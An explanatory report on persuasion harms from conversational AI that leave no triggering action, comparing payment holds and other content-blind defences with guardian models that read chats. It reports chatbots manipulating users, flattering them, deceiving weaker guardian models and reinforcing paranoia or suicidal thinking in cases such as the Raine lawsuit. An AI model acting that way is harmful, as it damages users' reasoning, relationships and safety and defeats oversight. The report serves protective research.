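# Persuasion harms that pass through no triggering action

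## What is a persuasion harm with no triggering action?

Conversational AI systems can change what people believe, how they feel and what they intend to do. Much of this influence is welcome, as when people ask a chatbot to explain a diagnosis or motivate them to go for a run, but some is not. A fraudster's chatbot can persuade someone to hand over their savings, and a companion app can make a lonely person more suspicious of everyone else even when no fraudster is involved. In this report, the persuader is the AI system in such a conversation, whether or not anyone built it to persuade. A guardian is an AI system or service that protects the user, and it may be much less capable than the persuader.

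A short conversation with a chatbot can change what people believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. In the first of their four experiments, the median conversation took about five minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

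A guardian can read the conversation and judge whether the persuader is manipulating the user, or it can ignore the conversation and wait for the user to do something risky. The second approach is a structural defence, which acts on events, timing or channels without judging whether an argument is true or manipulative. The triggering action is the observable act at which this defence can step in, such as making a payment, disclosing a credential or taking an irreversible decision.

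Pausing the triggering action suits fraud, because a fraud that never reaches a payment has mostly failed. But persuasion can also radicalize people, change their votes, encourage thoughts of self-harm or reduce their trust in others. These harms have no triggering action, because none of them requires an act that a bank or an app could pause.

### How a payment hold works

British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to process or refuse a payment. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gave them longer when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a customer's payment order follows from fraud or dishonesty by someone else. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may then delay the payment while it contacts the customer, or another relevant party such as the police, to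 work out whether the payment should go through. The delay can last only as long as those enquiries need, and never past the end of the fourth business day after the order arrived. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them. It also covers any charges or interest that the delay costs them.

Meanwhile the money stays in the customer's account but they can't spend it, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The customer can read the bank's reasons, answer its questions and think again, and the bank can try to dissuade them from paying by some other route. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* described the aim as giving banks time to "break the spell" of fraudsters, with romance scams as an example.

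This takes some judgement. The Financial Conduct Authority asks for an objective factual basis and warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, since plenty of people have erratic accounts for good reasons. But the judgement starts from the payment, so nobody at the bank has to read six weeks of affectionate messages and decide whether they were sincere.

Singapore's version is closer to a purely numerical rule. Seven large retail banks monitor personal accounts holding at least S$50,000, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If a digital transfer brings the past day's withdrawals to more than half the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it. During a hold, which the association calls a "cognitive break", the customer can cancel the transfer, or verify it with the bank if it's urgent.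 If they do nothing, the transfer goes through after 24 hours. The association says in *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) that a lower threshold could produce too many false alerts, and that customers can't approve a recipient in advance to avoid the hold. That restriction makes sense because a scammer would presumably start by asking the victim to pre-approve the recipient.

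Both schemes depend on the fact that, in this kind of fraud, the loss happens through an action the bank can see and pause before it is complete, and that pausing an honest payment by mistake usually does little harm.

### Why not judge what was said?

A guardian that read the conversation could in principle catch much more. There are three reasons not to read it, some stronger than others.

One is that a persuader good enough to mislead the user may also mislead the guardian, particularly if the guardian is a small, cheap model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested language models as legal decision tools, found that smaller models were far easier to sway than larger ones in one-to-one persuasion.

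In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting the answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when there was no explanation, and a plausible explanation lowered that rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. The rate fell by about 20 points for the eight openly available models, all fairly small, while two of the six proprietary models became stricter. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better than plain ones, so a guardian can't protect itself just by distrusting pushy rhetoric. However, checking answers about images is a fairly different task from spotting manipulation in a chat.

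Checking facts doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue only with accurate claims, about 6% of its claims for the conspiracy theories were still rated false, and belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points. The chatbot could select true but suggestive details and leave out the context. A guardian checking one claim at a time would have passed nearly all of them. A guardian that spots the manipulation still has to convince the user, against the chatbot's arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which this kind of system was more persuasive than political consultants.

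Still, people won't always be out-argued. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model monitored the conversation and gave the user non-binding advice, which helped in simulations and with real users. The main difficulty was false positives, which can make people overly cautious.

Another reason is that the guardian often can't read the conversation. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message, and even without it, a bank has no access to a chat in another company's app. The company that runs the persuader can usually read the conversation, but it may be the party the user should rely on least. *LLM Wardens* suggests local models as one way to preserve privacy. A guardian on the user's own device could read what the user reads, but a model that fits on a phone is small, and small models are the easiest to out-argue.

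The remaining objection is political. Someone has to decide which arguments count as manipulation, and on subjects like immigration or abortion that means sorting lawful opinions into acceptable and suspect ones. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, warns that even a careful attempt to ensure truthfulness would be hard to carry out without locking in existing biases. *LLM Wardens* raises a practical form of the problem, which is that a guardian may be more suspicious of some value systems than others. Better models would do little to answer this objection, since a very capable biased guardian is arguably worse than a weak one.

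### Three chats with the same record

Suppose Moira, Dev and Tom each spend twelve minutes with a chatbot. They send the same number of messages and receive the same number of words in reply. After her chat, Moira transfers £5,000 to an account that a fraudster controls. Dev decides to vote for a different party. Tom comes away believing that his friends can't be trusted.

Everything a service could log about these chats without reading them is the same. A measurement of that sort, such as a conversation's length, frequency, time of day or volume of text, is a content-blind signal. (Riana Pfefferkorn, in a survey of online services, uses the related term "content-oblivious".)

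Moira's bank has a chance to stop the payment when she requests it, regardless of how long she chatted. It may not do so, because £5,000 to a new recipient may be merely unusual, and the bank would want something more, perhaps intelligence about the receiving account. In Singapore, a transfer of that size would be too small to trigger the 50% rule by itself. Dev and Tom never ask anyone to carry anything out, so their cases offer no comparable moment to intervene.

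An alarm based on usage records is a rule that singles out individual users as probably harmed or at risk. If Moira, Dev and Tom have identical records, the alarm must flag either all three, along with everyone else who asked about pasta or tax returns in much the same way that evening, or none of them. Real records are never quite identical, and whether people who come to harm leave different traces on average is an empirical question. The example shows only that a difference isn't guaranteed.

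A blanket limit restricts time, speed or volume for every user, without distinguishing between them. For example, one possible defence that *Risks from AI persuasion* lists is not letting people spend too much time interacting with AI.

The obstacle to a hold varies by harm. Dev will eventually cast a vote he can't take back, but the law keeps it secret so that no employer, party or app can find out how he voted. A service with the power to pause suspicious votes would be a much bigger problem than the one it solved.

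With self-harm and violence, the act may be visible but come too late for anyone to prevent the harm, or it may never come. A person can live for months with self-harm ideation, meaning thoughts of injuring or killing oneself, and those months are already a harm even if no attempt follows. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) cites the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. A defence that responded only to the act would not have intervened during those six weeks, and would then have had almost no time to help.

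Tom's case involves no act. He may answer fewer messages from his friends, but people also do that for ordinary reasons, such as having a new baby. His case could still get worse. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI that manipulates a person into believing they have no friends, which leads the person to self-harm.

The last experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that a belief may grow much stronger without soon showing up in behaviour. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat and rated how likely they were to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, arguing for the theories, raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people willing to post in favour rose by only 8.8 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish confidently from chance. Somebody watching for public posts would have missed most of the change in belief.

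### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

So far "harm" has meant both a stolen £5,000 and a changed vote, which is too loose. El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. One conversation often contains both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

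They then distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation harms the process whatever the outcome, because it bypasses or undermines the person's ability to reason, which rational persuasion doesn't do. Either kind of persuasion can end in a bad outcome. Someone may give sound reasons for cooking a child a nutritious meal, and the child may turn out to be allergic to it. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight.

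In experiments, too, the two sorts of harm don't reliably occur together. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the studies on public policy, a model told to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for a model given the same goal without that instruction. Both influenced people more than static information cards did, with no significant difference between the two models. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. So even a guardian that counted every manipulative tactic couldn't reliably tell whose mind had changed.

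*AI Watchdog* (2026), a test of a tool that warns users about manipulative chatbot turns, likewise treats noticing manipulation and resisting it as separate outcomes. It measures resistance by the options people choose at set decision points, and Tom's chat has none. The proposed European ban on manipulative AI that El-Sayed and colleagues quote was also based on decisions. It covered techniques that cause someone to "take a decision that that person would not have otherwise taken". Moira and Dev took such a decision, but it's hard to say what Tom decided.

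Dev's vote is the awkward case, because his ballot and the twelve-minute record look the same whether or not the chatbot did harm. If it told him accurate things about the parties' tax plans and he changed his mind, nobody harmed him, and the conversation did what political argument is supposed to do. If it invented a scandal, it harmed the process, even if he would have chosen the same party anyway. A changed mind is not in itself a harm, and any alarm that treated it as one would tend to flag people whose beliefs had become more accurate. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 16% of the people whose chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot argued for one. Even an alarm that could measure belief directly, and went off at 40 points, would have flagged more than two people talked out of a conspiracy theory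 for each person talked into one. Asking users wouldn't have helped, since they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger.

To tell a harmful change from a harmless one, an alarm needs information about either the means or the result. The means are in the words of the conversation, which content-blind signals such as length exclude by definition. Whether the result is harmful depends on facts about the person's life that may not appear in the conversation at all. Tom's new belief is a serious harm if his friends are decent people, but very useful to him if one of them has been stealing from him.

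## Can changed votes and lost trust be observed in an individual?

A changed vote or a loss of trust might leave a trace that an alarm could detect, even though nobody can pause either one. Researchers have measured both in experiments, mostly by questioning people before and after they talk to a chatbot. They have studied votes more than trust.

### Asking voters before and after a chat

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before three national elections. In the American one, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot, which took about eight minutes. The researchers had randomly given each person a chatbot that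 argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. They told participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed its aim only afterwards. (A summary by Nature Asia (2025) says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which doesn't match the researchers' own account of the American experiment.)

After the chat, the two groups differed by 2.9 points. The same comparison gave a gap of 10.0 points in Canada (Mark Carney versus Pierre Poilievre) and 9.9 in Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski versus Karol Nawrocki). These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the average effect of either one was smaller. Americans had presumably heard most of the arguments about Trump already. On a less familiar question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelics, the gap was 22.7 points among the 193 people who began without an extreme view.

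A usage log wouldn't have shown what made these conversations persuasive. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland, although the format of the conversation stayed the same. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot made less accurate claims than the pro-Harris one, which a count of minutes and turns wouldn't show either. In Poland, a chatbot that didn't personalize its arguments was about as persuasive as one that did, so another structural defence, keeping personal details from the persuader, might have made little difference.

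About 84% of the Americans came back more than a month later. Lin and colleagues estimate that a third of the initial shift remained, based on how far each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up. A simpler comparison of the two groups found a gap about a quarter of the original size, too small to distinguish from zero with fewer people taking part. The pro-Harris group was still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, while the matching figure for Trump was almost exactly zero. Some of the effect probably lasted, but the evidence for that is much weaker than for the immediate shift.

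Participants reported whom they preferred, how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were held that day, so these figures don't measure actual votes. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier draft of the paper, one referee pointed out that the researchers hadn't measured any real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The Canadian and Polish experiments relied on stated intentions too.

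Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with the kind of video campaigns already use. Their two survey experiments had 19,145 participants in total. In part of the first, one group watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. A second group chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy, and a third watched an unrelated video. Compared with the third group, the campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

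The chatbots also did better when arguing against a higher minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9. This comparison is less reliable because a technical fault had replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so the researchers had to use an adjusted figure from an earlier study. The second experiment, which had no video for comparison, tested four models. Their average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

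The median conversation had seven turns, so the chatbots probably held people's attention for longer than a one-minute video could. The result is still real, but some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra attention. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions about policies right after the chat, and these are less closely tied to voting than opinions about candidates.

An exploratory analysis found that chatbots changed more minds in conversations where they urged people to act, for example by phoning a representative or signing a petition. This is only a correlation, but such acts are at least observable. However, few people would want a service to hold their petition signature for 24 hours because they had been talking to a chatbot.

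### What the secret ballot hides

Until the Ballot Act of 1872, British voters declared their choices in public, and printers often published poll books listing who had voted for whom, so a landlord could look up how his tenants had voted. The secret ballot ended this by making a vote very hard to verify, even for a voter who wants to prove it, which also makes buying votes a poor investment. The protection works because it has no exceptions, so even someone who wants to protect voters can't have access to their individual votes.

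Turnout is less private, since American states keep records of who voted, though not of how, and campaigns use them. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, each chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting on its own side by two or three points. It had no detectable effect on the other side, even though the researchers had told it to discourage them from voting. A guardian with the turnout records would therefore mostly find people who voted when they might have stayed at home, which is not the harm most people worry about. If a chatbot did discourage someone from voting, the record would look the same as if they had been too busy to vote.

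Even a guardian that could open the ballots could not reliably tell whose vote a chatbot had changed. In the American experiment, about 48.5% of people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot said they would vote for Harris, compared with about 51.6% of those who talked to the pro-Harris one. If nobody moved against their chatbot's arguments, only about 3 of every 52 Harris voters in the second group would have chosen differently after talking to the other chatbot. An alarm that flagged all 52 would be wrong in about 94% of cases. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In Canada, about 26% of people chose Poilievre after the pro-Carney chat, compared with about 36% after the pro-Poilievre one. Under the same assumption, an alarm that flagged everyone who chose him after the pro-Poilievre chat would still be wrong nearly three times out of four.

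Knowing how Dev had planned to vote before his chat would let the guardian see that he switched. But people switch during campaigns for many reasons, and their answers also vary for no particular reason. In Canada, Carney supporters who had put their chance of voting at 100% lowered it by an average of 1.2 points after talking to a chatbot that argued for him. Lin and colleagues explain a similar dip in Poland as regression to the mean, since an answer that starts at 100% can't rise. A small change in one person's answers is therefore hard to interpret.

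A record could show, at most, that Dev's stated voting preference changed around the time of the conversation. It couldn't show that the conversation caused the change, because nobody can observe how he would have voted without it. In the experiments, the randomly assigned comparison group shows how people would have voted without the conversation, but only on average.

### Does the election date help?

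The date of Dev's vote is public, whereas a bank can't know in advance when a fraudster will ask Moira for money. Many countries already use the voting date in election silence laws, which ban campaigning just before and during a vote.

Poland's Electoral Code bans campaigning from 24 hours before election day until voting ends. For the first round of the 2025 presidential election, on Sunday 18 May, the ban lasted 45 hours, from midnight at the end of Friday until 9 p.m. on Sunday. France has a similar rule.

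Enforcing the start and end of the election silence takes only a clock, but enforcing the ban requires judging what a message says. The Polish code defines campaigning as publicly encouraging people to vote in a particular way, so someone has to decide whether a given message does that. This is easy for a party leaflet but much harder for a chatbot's answer to a question about which party would cut the user's taxes. Because that exchange is private, it may not count as public encouragement at all.

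A regulator could instead ask chatbots to refuse every question about politics for the weekend. This would remove much of the political objection to judging content, because nobody would have to rule on which arguments are manipulative. But the system would still have to check whether each message was about politics, and it might turn away people who only wanted to find their polling station. A fully content-blind rule would have to switch off every chatbot for 45 hours, including those people use for work.

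Even that would come too late for most conversations. One of the referees says the American experiment followed up after 41 days. If a third of a shift in opinion remains by then and the rest fades at a steady rate, the shift loses only about 5% of its size over a 45-hour silence. Opinions may well fade faster at first, so a shift from a conversation on Friday evening might shrink more, but one from early April would barely change during the silence. In countries with early voting, many people will have voted before any silence begins.

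American courts would probably not allow such a law in any case. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't punish a newspaper editor for an election-day editorial that urged people to vote a certain way.

### Do the laboratory effects happen outside?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI messages mostly don't change votes. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, between 10% and 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli reasons that a late swing caused by AI messages should have favoured the Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations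 had little success either. OpenAI's first report on the subject covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, reaches a similar view more tentatively. Linch describes experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI was better than expert debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations, although the sums were fractions of a pound. Linch still places current AI persuasion somewhere between a median person and a median professional, because Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of the real world than to the experiments.

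The usual explanation for the gap is attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points out that researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to reach people first. Simon cites an earlier estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not transformative.

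The reply rate is the most useful of Tadepalli's figures because it is a direct count. If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and the chatbot shifts the vote by ten percentage points among them, the vote in the whole targeted group moves by less than 0.2 points. The polling argument is weaker, because an effect that small would be undetectable within a four-point polling error. The polls would also have matched the result if voters won over by a chatbot in September had told pollsters their new choice in October. The Republicans' losses are weak evidence too, since they spent their money on ads and the laboratory effects come from conversations.

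Attention is also less of an obstacle in Dev's case, because he opened the chatbot himself, as people do when they want advice. Tadepalli deliberately looks only at political and social media messaging, so we can learn fairly little from the midterm evidence about assistants that people already consult and trust.

However, one of Linch's examples comes from one of the few places where a changed mind can be observed. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Users who change their minds are supposed to say so publicly and award a point to whoever persuaded them. The researchers found a large effect, with the accounts doing about as well as the top 2% of real users. But the forum attracts people who are open to changing their minds, so it's a poor guide to how the average voter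 would respond.

The lack of evidence elsewhere should count against a harm only to the extent that the harm would have produced evidence. An AI campaign that swung an election would probably have left some, such as a high reply rate or a boasting consultant. The lack of such evidence is a good reason to doubt that campaign chatbots are deciding elections, but a much weaker reason to think that no individual has been misled. If chatbots misled a thousand people like Dev, half in each direction, the effects would cancel out in the national result, and only a comparison between groups could reveal them.

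### How researchers measure trust in other people

Unlike a changed vote, Tom's loss of trust isn't recorded even on a secret ballot, so researchers usually have to ask people about trust. The standard question, included in the General Social Survey of Americans since 1972, is whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people. It works reasonably well for comparing countries or decades but is crude for a single person. Tom could truthfully answer that most people can be trusted, because he has lost trust only in his friends. The World Values Survey partly deals with this by having separate questions about family, neighbours, people the respondent knows personally and people they meet for the first time.

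Economists often measure trust with a game instead of a questionnaire. One player gets some money and can send any part of it to another player. The experimenter triples whatever they send, and the other player decides how much to return. The amount sent is an observable act of trust. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser et al., 2000) compared the two methods and found that answers to the standard question predicted how much people returned, but not how much they sent. Returning money is closer to being trustworthy than to being trusting. If a direct question and a purpose-built game give different results for the same person, a log of when he uses his phone probably won't reveal much about his trust.

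### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Replika is a companion chatbot that users often treat as a friend or partner. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, 78 in the chatbot group. Participants filled in questionnaires on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, including a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item scale of social health, which covers, for example, whether people feel they belong in their community.

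The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or social health. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. The one significant difference was in how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the word-game group 1.46, with a similar gap on day 14. By day 21 there was no significant difference. The chats may have made people keener to see their friends or left them unsatisfied, so it isn't clear whether the temporary gap was good or bad.

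The null results deserve some weight, because the comparison was randomized and participants kept to the task on an average of 6.6 days a week. They don't rule out much, though. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, a large effect for three weeks of short chats. The average could also stay the same if a few people got much worse while others got a little better. Guingrich and Graziano didn't ask about trust in other people. The closest thing they measured was loneliness, and they cite earlier work suggesting that chronically lonely people may be more distrustful.

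A more detailed analysis found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships, but their scores on the social health scale showed no such pattern. A person's own account of how a chatbot has affected their social life may therefore not match a separate measurement of it. In the word-game group, the people who most attributed a mind to the games also reported larger social effects, so part of the pattern may reflect how some people fill in questionnaires.

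The usage logs wouldn't have explained the differences between people either, because everyone in the chatbot group followed much the same schedule. Those who began the study wanting more company were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike.

### Flattery and the missing apology

Replika had no instructions to turn anyone against their friends, but a chatbot may damage a friendship without them, simply by agreeing with the user. This tendency to flatter and agree is known as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

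They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would be misled.

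This is closer to Tom's case than the Replika trial is, because the conversation was about a particular person in the user's life. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, and didn't check whether the friendships suffered. Being unwilling to apologize to someone is also different from distrusting them. If the effect does carry over into life, the harm is an apology that never happens, and a messaging app can't record a message Tom never sent.

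AI can also reduce trust in someone without any persuasive conversation. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI for their work. These experiments concern a loss of trust in one person for a known reason, and they don't establish whether large amounts of AI-generated content make people more suspicious of everyone.

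The best record of Tom's trust in his friends would be a questionnaire that he filled in every week. If his trust fell steadily, the answers would probably show it. They wouldn't show whether the chatbot was responsible or whether his friends had given him good reason to trust them less, and Tom might say that he had become a better judge of character. Without the questionnaire, a guardian would have to guess from his phone, where it isn't even clear whether lost trust would lead to more messages or fewer. Someone who has stopped trusting his friends may message them less, or he may message them constantly to find out where they are.

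## What can be observed before self-harm or political violence?

Thoughts of self-harm and sympathy for political violence sometimes lead to a particular act, while losing trust in a friend doesn't have to. After a death or an attack, relatives, journalists and lawyers search the records and often find signs that seem obvious. The signs would seem less obvious next to the records of everyone who had similar thoughts and never acted on them, but people rarely have a reason to look at those.

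### Most people who have the thoughts never act

Self-harm ideation ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a detailed plan, whereas a suicide attempt is an act with at least some intention of dying. The thoughts are far more common than the attempts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 12.8 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2023, 3.7 million made a plan, and 1.5 million, or about 12% of those who had seriously thought about it, made an attempt. About 49,000 people died by suicide that year, roughly one for every 260 adults who had seriously thought about it.

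The symptoms that accompany suicidal thoughts are a poor guide to who will attempt suicide. Klonsky and May (2014), in *Differentiating Suicide Attempters from Suicide Ideators*, point out that depression and hopelessness are much more common in people who have suicidal thoughts than in people who don't. But these symptoms differ much less between people who have attempted suicide and people who have only thought about it. Whether someone with suicidal thoughts makes an attempt seems to depend partly on practical matters, such as access to a means.

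There may also be little time to observe warning signs. *Cross-national prevalence and risk factors for suicidal ideation, plans and attempts* (Nock, Borges and colleagues, 2008) used interviews with nearly 85,000 adults in 17 countries. It found that 60% of transitions from suicidal thoughts to a plan or attempt happened within a year of the first thoughts. An alarm that needed a year of worsening records would be too late in most of these cases.

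However, an alarm for suicidal ideation can be useful even if it doesn't predict attempts, because someone who is thinking about suicide may need help whether or not they would ever attempt it.

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, describe political opinions and actions as two separate pyramids. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a given political cause. Above them are sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to take part in that violence. The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing for the cause. Next come activists, who stay within the law, then radicals, who break it, and finally terrorists, who attack civilians.

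People can skip levels in either pyramid, and they can rise in one without rising in the other. Most people who think political violence is justified never commit any. Some people join violent groups because a friend has joined, or for revenge or excitement, and pick up the ideology later or not at all. So a persuader can move someone up the opinion pyramid without bringing them closer to violence. An alarm that treated the new opinion as a sign of coming violence would mostly flag people who have every right to hold it.

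### Risk that builds up gradually

Many safety tests for chatbots look for a single bad answer, such as a reply that encourages a suicidal user. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that these tests miss how the harm usually develops. Morrin describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. The risk often builds over the whole exchange, so there may be no single message at which the conversation becomes dangerous. Newer tests tend to run for about five turns, but a harmful conversation can last for hundreds.

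If that's right, it is a problem for both structural defences and simple content filters. A bank can hold a payment and a filter can flag an alarming sentence, but a gradual decline might never produce either.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Technological folie à deux* that a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's suspicions. When a user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot, which tends to agree with people, partly confirms it. The user becomes more certain and says so, and this stronger statement shapes the chatbot's next reply. To test this, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with different levels of paranoia and another play the chatbot, with one of six personas ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. In over 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

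The simulated conversations all lasted ten turns, so their length couldn't have distinguished the ones that spiralled. Dohnány and colleagues also warn that content filters catch frank statements about suicide but are fairly insensitive to this slow reinforcement. A language model playing a paranoid person may be easier to lead than a real person with paranoia, so the simulation is better evidence about how chatbots behave than about what happens to people.

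The evidence behind the trajectory argument is also limited. Morrin relies largely on publicly reported cases and on what clinicians have seen, and both over-represent conversations that ended badly. Anyone who starts from a death and looks back through the earlier conversations will probably find a trajectory leading up to it. To learn how often the same trajectory ends without harm, researchers would need records from people who came to no harm.

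Still, some of the harms that Morrin lists should matter to a guardian that can't read the conversation. They include compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot, and they can all occur without a single unsafe message. Two of them could be detected without reading messages. Compulsive use shows up as long or frequent sessions, and lost sleep could show up as messages sent at 3 a.m. every night, though the user may be working a night shift or feeding a baby. Withdrawal from other people happens outside the app, and there is no obvious way to measure narrowing of attention from session times or message counts.

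Drawing on psychiatric practice, Morrin also warns that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Others say things that are disorganized and apparently untethered from reality, yet pose no danger to anyone. This is a problem for a guardian that reads the text, since two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. It may be a bigger problem for a guardian that counts messages, because an alarm set to detect rising use will record an improvement if a person in danger goes quiet.

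People who tell a psychiatrist very little may tell a chatbot more, but we don't know whether they do. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Several said they told the chatbot things they kept from friends or family because they feared being judged or becoming a burden.

### How many users show signs of a crisis?

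The best-known estimates come from OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show each of these signs:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (this also counts implicit signs and ideation) |
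| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week. On that basis, 0.15% is about a million people and 0.07% is about half a million. Some users show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI got these figures by analysing what people wrote, and couldn't have got them from a log of session lengths. The company says detection is difficult even with the text. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimates a lot, and a system that finds a useful share of them will also flag some harmless conversations.

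The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many users were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have felt better afterwards. OpenAI could count only people who wrote something recognizable, so the estimate leaves out anyone who said nothing about their state of mind. If Morrin's warning applies to chatbots, those left out include some of the people at greatest risk.

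### What the records contained in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they say that he started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with difficult schoolwork.

A guardian who saw only his usage log would have seen an account that was active from September until April. Morrin says that more than 3,000 messages concerned his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The guardian would have seen a count at least that high, but not what the messages were about. That is about 14 messages a day over seven months, which wouldn't have stood out much. The hours would have been more noticeable. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, according to the part of the complaint quoted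 in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

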